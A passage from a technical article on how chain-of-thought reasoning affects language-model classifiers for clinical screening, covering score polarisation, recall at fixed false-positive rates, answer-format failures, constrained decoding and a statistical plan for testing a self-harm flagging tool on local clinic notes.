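| QwQ-32B, all hallucination tests | 81.4% / 85.8% | 51.8% / 39.2% |
| QwQ-32B, PubMedQA | 89.6% / 83.7% | 54.0% / 23.6% |
| QwQ-32B, CovidQA | 85.1% / 94.8% | 26.6% / 70.6% |
| Lynx-8B, PubMedQA | 68.3% / 86.7% | 28.0% / 20.6% |
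| Lynx-8B, CovidQA | 91.3% / 95.7% | 68.8% / 57.4% |

For the fine-tuned Llama model, reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but cut recall at a 1% false positive rate by almost two-thirds. At these rates, in a queue of 10,000 records with 100 true cases, the model would find 14 cases with reasoning and 40 without it, with about 99 false alarms either way. The rates come from safety tests, so they can't predict a clinical tool's performance, but they show that a model's accuracy can rise even when it finds far fewer cases at a fixed false positive rate.

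PubMedQA and CovidQA contain biomedical questions, so they are the closest of these tests to medicine. Reasoning made QwQ worse on both measures on PubMedQA but better on both on CovidQA, where K2-Think and the DeepSeek model also gained recall. Lynx-8B showed the more usual trade-off on both datasets, with higher accuracy and lower recall.

QwQ's two results seem to differ because more false alarms remained after reasoning on PubMedQA than on CovidQA. At the normal threshold of 0.5, QwQ with reasoning wrongly flagged 27.6% of the faithful answers on PubMedQA but only 2.4% on CovidQA. Raising the threshold removes false alarms without losing many true cases only if the false alarms have lower scores than the true cases, and many of the false alarms on PubMedQA apparently did not.

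Here d′ also becomes less useful. QwQ's sensitivity of 95.0% and false positive rate of 27.6% on PubMedQA give a d′ of 2.24. If its scores formed two bell curves of equal width, it would find about 47% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, but it found 23.6%.

Every model's average recall at a 1% false positive rate was lower with reasoning on each task, although K2-Think lost only 1.1 points on hallucination detection. The gap often shrank or disappeared at higher false positive rates. For example, QwQ's recall on hallucination detection was about the same with and without reasoning at a 3% false positive rate, and 3.5 points higher with reasoning at 5%.

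Accuracy had more exceptions. On safety detection, reasoning lowered the average accuracy of the DeepSeek model from 81.9% to 80.2% and of the zero-shot Llama 3 8B from 80.0% to 77.7%. Results for single datasets also need caution, because a 1% limit on false alarms can depend on very few records. The reported percentages for PubMedQA imply 500 faithful answers, so the limit allowed only five false alarms.

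Chegini and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in March 2026 with the same main conclusions.

### Why reasoning makes scores extreme

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss of recall to polarised scores. With reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama model gave most records a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it classified wrongly. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to have lower confidence.

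They also cut off the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities at that point. In one example, the probability of labeling a harmless request "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. The average probability of the positive label also rose during the reasoning for the false positives in both tasks.

After a model reasons, the probability it gives a label mainly reflects what that chain of reasoning concluded, so an extreme score doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is strong. Once the chain includes "the note describes self-harm", the model will almost certainly choose "yes", because that label fits the text. The probability gives little indication of whether another chain would have reached the same conclusion.

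Other studies have found similar effects. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), three models rated emotions in videos, and reasoning pushed the probability of the chosen rating close to 1. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) reports that label probabilities became so extreme after reasoning that choosing a threshold was no longer effective, and that probabilities obtained without reasoning gave better results.

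*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) shows why the lost gradations matter. The models it tested judged the quality of other models' answers. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, worked better than taking the most likely rating. When ratings were averaged this way, the models judged better without a chain of thought than with one in 30 of 40 comparisons.

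Extreme scores can also have causes other than reasoning. *Represented but misread* found that models had more extreme probabilities after post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Switching thinking off therefore doesn't guarantee a useful range of scores.

### Confidence can improve while ranking gets worse

Reasoning can also make confidence look more reliable on average. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. A model that always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't help a clinician decide which answers to check.

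*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models with the same architecture and size. Reasoning raised precision by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but AUROC, here a measure of how well confidence ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, fell by 23.3%. Higher precision explained the better calibration, and reasoning had no significant further effect on it. The study tested long generated texts, so the size of these changes may not apply to single labels.

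A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a screening threshold will work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) argues more generally that calibration error can't distinguish models that differ in discrimination and bias.

Recent medical results are also hard to attribute to reasoning. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning had a calibration error of 0.074 and GPT-6 Luna had 0.113, but these are different models. Yang and colleagues' single-pass models had lower errors than the corresponding Qwen models (0.07 against 0.13 for Clef and 0.12 against 0.20 for Clef-flash), but this may be because the single-pass models were trained to return probabilities.

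### Averaging over several chains

One way to recover a graded score is to sample several chains for the same record. A score read after one chain is P(y | x, r), the probability of label y given record x and reasoning r. The model's overall probability of reaching that label through reasoning averages over all the chains it might write:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Each chain counts in proportion to its probability. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses this formula and points out that the result differs from the probability with thinking off, which involves no chains. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty before reasoning from uncertainty after one particular chain.

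Suppose a model writes ten chains about the forearm note. Seven end with a 0.99 probability of self-harm and three with 0.01. The average is:

(7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.696

A single chain would give 0.99 or 0.01, and neither score shows that the chains disagree. Suppose all ten chains give 0.99 for another note. With one chain per note, the two notes would get the same score 70% of the time. If each note's ten scores were averaged instead, a threshold of 0.9 would flag only the second note.

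Averaging ten chains still gives only a rough estimate. If the true average is 0.696, the standard error is about 0.14, and halving it would take 40 chains. Ten polarised chains also produce only about eleven distinct scores, and many non-cases could share the highest one. If more than 1% of them did, the only way to keep the false positive rate to 1% would be to flag nobody.

In the Korean study, R1 took 35.8 seconds per conversation, compared with 1.5 for V3, so running ten R1 chains one after another would take about six minutes per conversation. Running them at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

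Averaging also can't correct a mistake that every chain makes. If all ten chains treat the 2019 overdose as current, the average will still be close to 1. Srirag and colleagues took a majority vote over five sampled answers, which mostly lowered agreement with the triage labels. But a majority vote keeps only the winning label, so their result doesn't show whether the share of votes would have been a useful score.

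*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes a method that keeps more of this information by averaging each answer's probability across independently sampled chains. It then sharpens the distribution to favour the best-supported answer. The average before sharpening is probably more useful for screening because it preserves the disagreement between chains.

### Combining direct and reasoned scores

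Another option, which takes less compute, is to average one direct score and one reasoned score. Suppose a non-case scores 0.09 directly and 0.99 after reasoning, while a true case scores 0.60 and 0.99. Their reasoned scores are identical, but their averages are 0.54 and 0.795, so a threshold between the averages can separate the two.

Chegini and colleagues tested this by weighting the two scores equally. For QwQ on CovidQA, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the combined score. Combining the scores needs only one extra pass through the model, because the direct answer doesn't require a long chain of reasoning.

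The combined score also did well on safety detection, but the results were less striking. For Qwen2.5-32B, it raised accuracy to 82.2%, from 80.5% without reasoning and 81.8% with reasoning. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 33.0%, better than the 24.1% with reasoning but below the 36.1% without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the combined score was slightly better than either mode on both measures. It therefore often keeps most of the benefit of each mode, but doesn't always match the better one.

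Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works less well. In a separate safety test of QwQ, Chegini and colleagues asked the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and compared it with the label probabilities.

| Score used | Recall at 1% false positives, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning made stated confidence somewhat more useful, but thresholds on direct label probabilities identified about twice as many cases. With reasoning on, thresholds on stated confidence identified no cases in four of the nine datasets. One likely reason is that models repeat a few confidence values. If 3% of non-cases share the highest value, any threshold that flags records will flag at least 3% of non-cases, so false positives cannot be kept to 1%.

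Telling a model to flag something only when it is more certain can help. QwQ's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat, a set of user requests, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% when the prompt told it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. Across the tests, though, direct answers were still better overall at a 1% false positive rate.

Developers can also use reasoning during training so that the trained model doesn't need it later. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) trained single-pass models on both the correct labels and a reasoning model's label probabilities. If the reasoning model was at least 80% confident without reasoning, they used its direct probabilities. Otherwise, they averaged its probabilities with and without reasoning.

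In an early experiment, training on probabilities from several models, including the reasoning model, gave 89.2% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 88.4% for training on correct labels alone. Because the probabilities came from a mix of models and each figure comes from a single training run, the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed to the gain.

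## How answers drift from the required format

A model can reach the right conclusion and still be scored as wrong, because a program has to extract a label from its final text. If that text contains no permitted label, or more than one, the score depends on the program's rules. Reasoning creates more opportunities for this, because it adds text in which a stray label can appear and uses tokens the model may need for its answer. However, reasoning sometimes produces fewer invalid answers.

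### From the final text to a label

For the forearm note, the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and the reference label is "no". The table shows six invented outputs and the label that each of three scoring rules would record for each one.

| Problem | Output | Accept only an exact label | Take the last "yes" or "no" | Treat anything but "yes" as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Negative for self-harm" | invalid | invalid | no |
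| Hedge | "Unclear, possibly accidental" | invalid | invalid | no |
| Two labels | "No for this visit, yes for history" | invalid | yes | no |
| Label taken from the reasoning | "Yes, she overdosed in 2019, but this cut was an accident. Answer: not self-harm" | invalid | yes | no |
| Token limit reached | "The note mentions broken glass, which suggests" | invalid | invalid | no |
| Empty reply | (nothing) | invalid | invalid | no |

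The exact-label rule rejects some answers a human reader would accept, such as "Negative for self-harm". Taking the last "yes" or "no" in each output as the label turns two outputs into false alarms. Treating anything but "yes" as "no" gives the right label every time, but only because this patient isn't a case. If she were, every answer in the wrong format would count as a missed case, and the results would not show that the format had failed.

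In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same saved outputs from Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the most common parsing failure was an output with several contradictory answers, and the second most common was an answer buried in very long text.

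Long reasoning can also leave no room for the answer, because the two often share one token limit. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B 256 tokens with thinking on, the reasoning used all of them. The average answer length was zero, yet the measured accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. With thinking off, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy on GSM8K from 51.55% to 93.18%.

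In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), 57% of responses to MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, hit the token limit. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of outputs without a readable answer from 9.8% to 3.3%. On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial examinations, several newer open models, including Mistral Large 4 and Qwen3.8 Flash, also sometimes kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

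### How to count unreadable answers

If invalid answers count as wrong, accuracy is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = valid-answer rate × accuracy among valid answers

Suppose that, with reasoning, a model gives a valid answer for 90% of records and gets 80% of those right. Without reasoning, it gives a valid answer for 99% and gets 76% of those right.

with reasoning: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

without reasoning: 0.99 × 0.76 = 0.75

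Reasoning made the readable answers 4 points more accurate but lowered the overall score by 3 points. If a higher token limit raised the share of readable answers to 99% and those answers stayed just as accurate, the model would score 79% with reasoning.

Studies use different rules for invalid answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* leaves them out of the accuracy calculation. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves out answers that hit a length limit but counts other unreadable answers as wrong. The BRIDGE benchmark substitutes a random label, and Zhu and colleagues dropped several models that strayed from the required format from their results tables. In the example, the choice of rule decides which setting appears better:

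| Rule for invalid answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 72% | 75% |
| Replace with a random "yes" or "no" | 77% | 76% |
| Leave out | 80% | 76% |

Leaving out invalid answers to compare judgement alone can mislead if those answers fall mostly on harder records. In the same example, suppose there are 1,000 records and 100 have no valid answer with reasoning. Direct answers are right on about 752 of the 1,000. If only 30 of those 752 are among the 100 records without a valid reasoning answer, direct answers are right on 722 of the other 900, or 80.2%. Reasoning is right on 720 of the same 900, or 80.0%, so its apparent 4-point lead came entirely from leaving out the harder records.

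Some evidence suggests that invalid answers are more common on harder items. On the graph problems in *GTA* (2026), the program failed to extract an answer from 0.5% of outputs for easy problems and 1.2% for hard ones. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports a larger difference for a very small model with 0.5 billion parameters, which gave no readable answer on 12.9% of the easiest mathematics problems and 20.2% of the hardest. Long or confusing clinical notes might have the same effect, though neither study tested them.

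In screening, the rule for counting unreadable answers also affects sensitivity. Suppose a queue has 100 true cases, and the model gives unreadable answers for 12 of them and flags 80 of the other 88. Sensitivity is 91% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable answers and 80% if they count as missed. A hospital could instead have staff read the notes with unreadable answers, but that takes time. If 90% of answers are valid, staff would have to read 1,000 notes from a queue of 10,000, so the valid-answer rate is worth monitoring once the model is in use.

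### Coding German tumour diagnoses

Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, tested models on 2,024 short tumour descriptions from a university hospital in Mainz. The models assigned each description an ICD-10 diagnosis code and, separately, a tumour-site code from ICD-O, a related catalogue for cancer. The researchers ran three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off.

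Thinking often lowered the share of exactly correct codes, but it slightly raised the share with the right first three characters, which give the broad category. Thinking also took more than 100 times as long, at 7.9 to 37 seconds per question instead of 0.05 to 0.19, so Lenz and colleagues tested it on only 10% of the descriptions. Small differences in accuracy are therefore uncertain.

Thinking didn't consistently make the format worse. Qwen3-32B produced malformed ICD-O codes 18% of the time with thinking and 22% without. The thinking test had about 200 descriptions, which gives the 18% a margin of error of about 5 points, so there may be no real difference. In some other tests, thinking produced more malformed codes. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from public coding catalogues reduced the rate far more, to 0.42% for Qwen3-32B. After fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models skipped thinking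 even in thinking mode, probably because their training examples gave answers without reasoning.

The researchers calculated accuracy among valid answers only. They argue that a wrong but well-formed code may be worse in practice than an unreadable one, which software can flag for review. They also report the share of invalid answers. The table uses that share to apply the decomposition to Qwen3-32B's ICD-O codes, before fine-tuning and with thinking off.

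| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-answer rate | 77.8% | 99.6% |
| Exact code correct, valid answers only | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Exact code correct, all answers | 15.8% | 25.9% |
| Broad category correct, valid answers only | 72.2% | 58.6% |
| Broad category correct, all answers | 56.2% | 58.4% |

Fine-tuning seems to have lowered accuracy on the broad category by almost 14 points among valid answers, but accuracy rose by about 2 points when invalid answers count as wrong. One possible reason is that the original model tended to give malformed codes for difficult descriptions, so excluding those answers raised its measured accuracy.

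Most of the malformed ICD-O answers were wrong in content as well as layout. Some were codes for the type of tumour instead of its site, and others were invented mixtures of the two, so a more forgiving extraction program could not have recovered the right code.

### Whether reasoning makes models neglect instructions

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models follow instructions with and without reasoning. It used two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required layout. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine several requirements. The table shows the percentage of requirements that some of the models met with a direct prompt and with a prompt to reason first.

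| Model | IFEval, direct / reasoning | ComplexBench, direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 / 59.0 | 55.8 / 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 / 77.3 | 66.8 / 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 / 79.5 | 67.5 / 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 / 90.2 | 69.8 / 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 / 84.3 | 71.2 / 71.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 / 56.4 | 60.4 / 58.3 |

The paper reports that the reasoning prompt lowered scores for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. Training models to reason reduced scores less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode scored 90.2 on IFEval and 69.0 on ComplexBench, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 and 71.1, all within 1.9 points of their general counterparts or above them. The largest losses therefore came from prompting general models to reason, as they did on the BRIDGE clinical tasks.

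When Li and colleagues read the outputs, they found that reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format) or putting the answer in quotation marks. It did harm when the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added an unrequested explanation. Such explanations seem the more likely problem in screening, where a model might correctly answer "no" and then add a sentence that keeps the extraction program from reading the answer correctly.

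The paper's explanation involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. For the set C of prompt tokens that state the rules, the researchers calculated the average attention weight:

constraint attention = (1 ÷ |C|) × Σⱼ aⱼ, for each token j in C

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j, averaged across the model's layers and attention heads. Constraint attention was usually lower while the model wrote its answer if it had reasoned first. Some decrease is inevitable, because the weights add up to one and reasoning adds many tokens that share them. But constraint attention fell further in cases where reasoning made the model break more rules. This is only a correlation, and the length of the reasoning did not predict how well models followed instructions.

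None of the remedies in the paper brought Llama 3 8B's IFEval score with reasoning back up to the 75.2 it achieved when answering directly. The best remedy, a separate classifier that decided when the model should reason, raised the score from 59.0 to 69.7. Adding worked examples lowered it to 36.8, so examples don't always improve formatting.

### Scoring the decision separately from the format

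An evaluator can also let the model answer freely and use a second model to convert the text into a label. Zabaleta and Lin (2026) did this in *SciLitBench*, where 22 open models read full research papers and decided whether each belonged in a literature review. Some models gave a strict "yes" or "no" only about 40% of the time. Smaller models and those that could read less text at once did worst, so the problem may be less severe with short clinical notes.

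The two-step method often made a large difference to F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Gemma 3 12B's F2 rose from 0.434 with a basic yes-or-no prompt to 0.893 when it answered in free text that was then converted. Llama 3.3 70B's score was already high and rose only from 0.976 to 0.981, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 0.649 to 0.277. The free-text prompt also asked the models to discuss the paper, so formatting alone doesn't explain these changes.

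With conversion in place, the models no longer had to produce the label themselves. Asking them to work through the inclusion criteria step by step then raised average F2 slightly, to 0.708, from 0.681 when they could discuss the paper in any order.

The second model can also introduce errors. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that this kind of conversion sometimes lowered accuracy considerably, for example on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset.

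### Restricting the answer to permitted labels

Constrained decoding prevents invalid answers while the model is writing. At each step, the software gives zero probability to any token that would break the required format and rescales the rest. For a one-token label, this is the same rescaling that produces label probabilities, so a "yes" at 0.06 and a "no" at 0.54 again become 0.10 and 0.90.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that this can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt, reasoning and required format stay the same and the correct answer is permitted. For a one-token label:

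P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) ÷ Z

Z is the total probability of the permitted labels, 0.60 in the example. Since Z is never greater than 1, dividing by it can't reduce the probability of the correct label. If "no" is correct, its probability rises from 0.54 to 0.90.

The proof counts invalid answers as wrong, so it leaves out the benefit of spotting them. A model that would have written "unclear" now has to write "yes" or "no", and staff lose the warning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this kind of error, a wrong answer in a valid format, as the main concern for small models. Allowing "insufficient information" as a label would keep some of the warning.

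In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on open models, constraining the output maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, limiting the answer to exactly four letters raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% with the same reasoning. Constraints also made the outputs of the largest models tested, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-32B, easier to parse, so even models of this size still needed them.

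However, asking for a structured format can itself lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models, without thinking, on mathematics, science and logic problems. Their average accuracy was 61.5% when they answered freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly further, to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Verma disagrees and attributes the loss to the decoder. In *The Format Tax*, the constraint also applied to the written reasoning, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the reasoning doesn't change.

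The timing of the constraint matters a great deal. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 34% on hard mathematics problems with detailed instructions to use JSON, but only 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer as a function call, because it wrote no reasoning first. *Thinking Before Constraining* let models reason freely and constrained only the final answer. Every output was then valid, and the method added 5 to 20 tokens.

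In *The Format Tax*, separating reasoning from formatting also recovered most of the lost accuracy. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Turning thinking on improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. These tests used difficult problems and formats more complex than a single word, so the loss from asking for a one-word screening label may be smaller.

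When asked for a particular format, some newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) scored about as well as they did with free answers, or better. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, another data format, its mathematics accuracy fell by 59.4 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Forcing it to use JSON did not lower its mathematics score.

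## How to test for these failures before deployment

Suppose a group of clinics wants a language model to flag notes that mention self-harm in the current episode of care. The clinics write 2,000 notes a week, and about 5% of them, or 100, are true cases. Published results vary too much between models, tasks and prompts for the clinics to predict whether reasoning will help, so they need to run a test on their own notes.

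The statistical steps in the following plan come from established work on comparing diagnostic tests. Other steps, such as running the same model with thinking on and off and leaving enough tokens for the answer, follow from the experiments on language models. The clinics' limits, the procedure for sorting errors and the length of the silent trial are recommendations based on judgement.

### Decide what a flag does

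To decide how many false alarms are acceptable, the team needs to know what happens after a flag. In these clinics, a nurse reads each flagged note the same day and decides whether to phone the patient. Reading a note takes four minutes and the nurse has 19 hours a week, enough for 285 notes. If the tool finds 90 of the 100 cases, the nurse has time for 195 false alarms among the other 1,900 notes. The highest acceptable false positive rate is therefore about 10%.

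The generative models in Morales Gil and colleagues' review had specificities of 0.80 to 0.96 for depression and anxiety. At those specificities, these clinics would get 76 to 380 false alarms a week, so a tool that matches published results could still overwhelm the nurse.

The team also has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. The table shows the weekly total of false alarms and misses, counting each miss as 19 or 50 false alarms.

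| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost, miss = 19 | Cost, miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 10% false positives | 10 | 190 | 380 | 690 |
| 95% sensitivity, 20% false positives | 5 | 380 | 475 | 630 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Flag no one | 100 | 0 | 1,900 | 5,000 |

The best rule depends on how much weight a miss is given, but the nurse could not keep up with a 20% false positive rate at either weight. Clinicians should set the weight and the 10% limit before anyone sees results. Otherwise the team could choose values that favour the model it already likes.

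### Collect and label local notes

The notes used for testing should come from the clinics that will use the tool, and should include incomplete and badly written ones. Research datasets are often cleaner than clinic records. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,532 psychiatric patients who had taken a sentence-completion test, then excluded 349 with missing depression scores or incomplete answers and 119 with an IQ below 70. Those exclusions may suit a research question, but a tool in clinical use would receive such patients' records too.

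A random sample of clinic notes would contain few cases. The team can include more by sampling from notes that match a keyword search, as long as it also samples notes that don't match. Suppose the clinics have 19,800 recent notes, and a search for terms such as "self-harm", "overdose" and "cut" matches 1,800 of them.

| Search result | Notes | Notes labelled | Notes represented by each | True cases found |
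|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1,800 | 600 | 3 | 309 |
| Not matched | 18,000 | 750 | 24 | 3 |

The 312 labelled cases represent 309 × 3 + 3 × 24 = 999 cases, or 5.0% of all the notes. If the team had labelled only the matched notes, the test would contain only cases that a keyword search could find, and the clinics need a language model least for those cases.

Two clinicians label every note independently, without seeing any model's answer. They follow a written guide that covers whether past self-harm counts. A third clinician settles disagreements, and the team keeps the original labels so it can later identify which were disputed.

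The team uses a separate set of tuning notes to write the prompt, choose any worked examples and set thresholds. All of one patient's notes go into the same set, because clinicians often copy text from one visit to the next. The team does not use the 1,350 test notes until every setting is final.

Lho and colleagues' study shows why this separation matters. They used preliminary tests to choose models and the number of examples, then scored the language models on the entire dataset. If the preliminary tests used the same patients, the final scores may be slightly too high.

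### Compare six ways to make the decision

The team classifies the same test notes in six ways:

- the chosen model with thinking off
- the same model with a low thinking setting
- the same model with a high thinking setting
- a general model
- a small classifier trained on other local notes
- the rule "flag everyone"

Only the comparisons between thinking settings isolate the effect of reasoning. If the model can't run with thinking off, its lowest setting is the closest substitute.

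The last two options show whether the clinics need a large language model at all. In Lho and colleagues' data, 810 of the 1,064 patients had clinically significant depression, so flagging everyone would have been 76.1% accurate. GPT-4o was more accurate than that without examples (81.4%) but less accurate with them (74.5%), and GPT-3.5 without examples was also less accurate (67.7%).

The best small classifier in that study was 82.2% accurate. Its AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.754 for the best language model, but this comparison favors the classifier because it gave graded scores, while the language models gave only yes-or-no answers. The researchers also tested the classifiers on a fifth of the patients and the language models on all of them, so they made no direct statistical comparison. Testing all the models on the same patients would have allowed one.

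Training a classifier is a realistic option. Sakai and Lam found that 35 of the 65 studies in their review fine-tuned a model on labelled examples and 17 relied on prompting. Their definition of a large language model includes BERT, an older and much smaller type of model that many hospitals could run themselves.

All the language models get the same instructions, labelling rules and permitted labels, and the same program parses every answer. Each setting gets enough tokens to finish its answer and has its own threshold, chosen on the tuning notes to target a false positive rate of at most 10%. With thinking on, getting a usable score may require averaging over several reasoning chains, and the time this takes counts towards that setting's total run time.

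The team classifies each note five times with the sampling settings it plans to use in practice. The first complete decision goes into the main comparison, and the other four show how often the label changes. Counting the five decisions as separate notes would make the sample look five times larger without adding patients.

### Count the disagreements

Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, prefer paired comparisons because testing the same people both ways reduces random variation. McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, lay out the results in two tables, one for true cases and one for non-cases. The first table for the clinics might look like this:

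| True cases | Thinking high flags | Thinking high misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off flags | 250 | 23 | 273 |
| Thinking off misses | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| Total | 258 | 54 | 312 |

Sensitivity is 87.5% with thinking off and 82.7% with thinking high. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be chance, using only the cases on which the settings disagree. If b and c are the two counts of disagreements:

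χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (23 − 8)² ÷ 31 = 7.26

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. If the two settings had reached these sensitivities on different groups of 312 cases, the p-value would have been about 0.09. The second table shows the same comparison for false alarms.

Six options make 15 pairs, and with that many tests a few small p-values will appear by chance. Lho and colleagues also had 15 pairs and required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 15, or 0.0033. The difference in the table would not meet that threshold. The team should therefore name the comparison of thinking off with thinking high as the main one in advance, and treat the others as exploratory.

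### How many cases the test needs

The number of true cases depends on the difference in sensitivity that the team wants to detect, δ, and the share of cases on which the two settings disagree, ψ:

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the same formula as the starting point for a more exact calculation. With 10% disagreement and a 5-point difference:

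n = [1.96 × 0.3162 + 0.84 × 0.3122]² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 312

The last column of the table shows how many unselected notes would contain that many cases at 5% prevalence.

| Disagreement (ψ) | Difference (δ) | True cases | Unselected notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 155 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 5 points | 312 | 6,240 |
| 20% | 5 points | 625 | 12,500 |
| 10% | 3 points | 869 | 17,380 |

It is hard to guess in advance how often two tests will disagree. McCray and colleagues planned a study of two ways to diagnose pancreatic cancer and found that the sensitivity comparison needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on how often the tests agreed. They recommend estimating agreement partway through the study and adjusting the sample size. The clinics can get a first estimate more easily by running both thinking settings on the tuning notes.

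Stark and colleagues require a new test to succeed on both sensitivity and specificity, and they calculate the chance of this by multiplying the separate chances. The chance of succeeding on both is 64% if each chance is 80%, and 81% if each is 90%. Raising the chance for sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase the number of cases needed from 312 to about 416.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a cheaper setting is good enough. Suppose there are only 60 cases, and the model finds four of them only with thinking high and three only with thinking off. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity from turning thinking off runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

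A non-inferiority test deals with this by setting a margin first. With a margin of 5 points, thinking off passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above −5. The 60-case test fails. In the 312-case example, the interval runs from about +1.4 to +8.3, so thinking off passes easily. If the settings are equally sensitive and disagree on 10% of cases, a simple approximation gives the number of cases needed:

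n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 314

The margin is a clinical decision. In these clinics, five points of sensitivity means five more missed patients every week.

The intervals in these examples come from a simple approximation that can extend beyond possible values, which is why Stark and colleagues recommend Tango's score interval instead. *Compbdt*, a program for paired diagnostic tests, replaces McNemar's test with alternatives such as the Wald test for samples of up to 100 people with a prevalence of 10% or less. Such a sample would typically contain ten cases or fewer, so the clinics would learn little about sensitivity whichever statistical test they used.

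### Reweight before estimating performance

The labelled notes contain far more cases than the live queue, and their non-cases are also unusual, since many contain words such as "overdose". To estimate live performance, the team multiplies each result by the number of notes it represents, 3 for a matched note and 24 for an unmatched one. With thinking off, the results might be:

| | Matched notes | Unmatched notes | Unweighted | Weighted |
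|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 272 of 309 | 1 of 3 | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| False positive rate | 87 of 291 | 30 of 747 | 11.3% | 5.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 272 of 359 | 1 of 31 | 70.0% | 46.1% |

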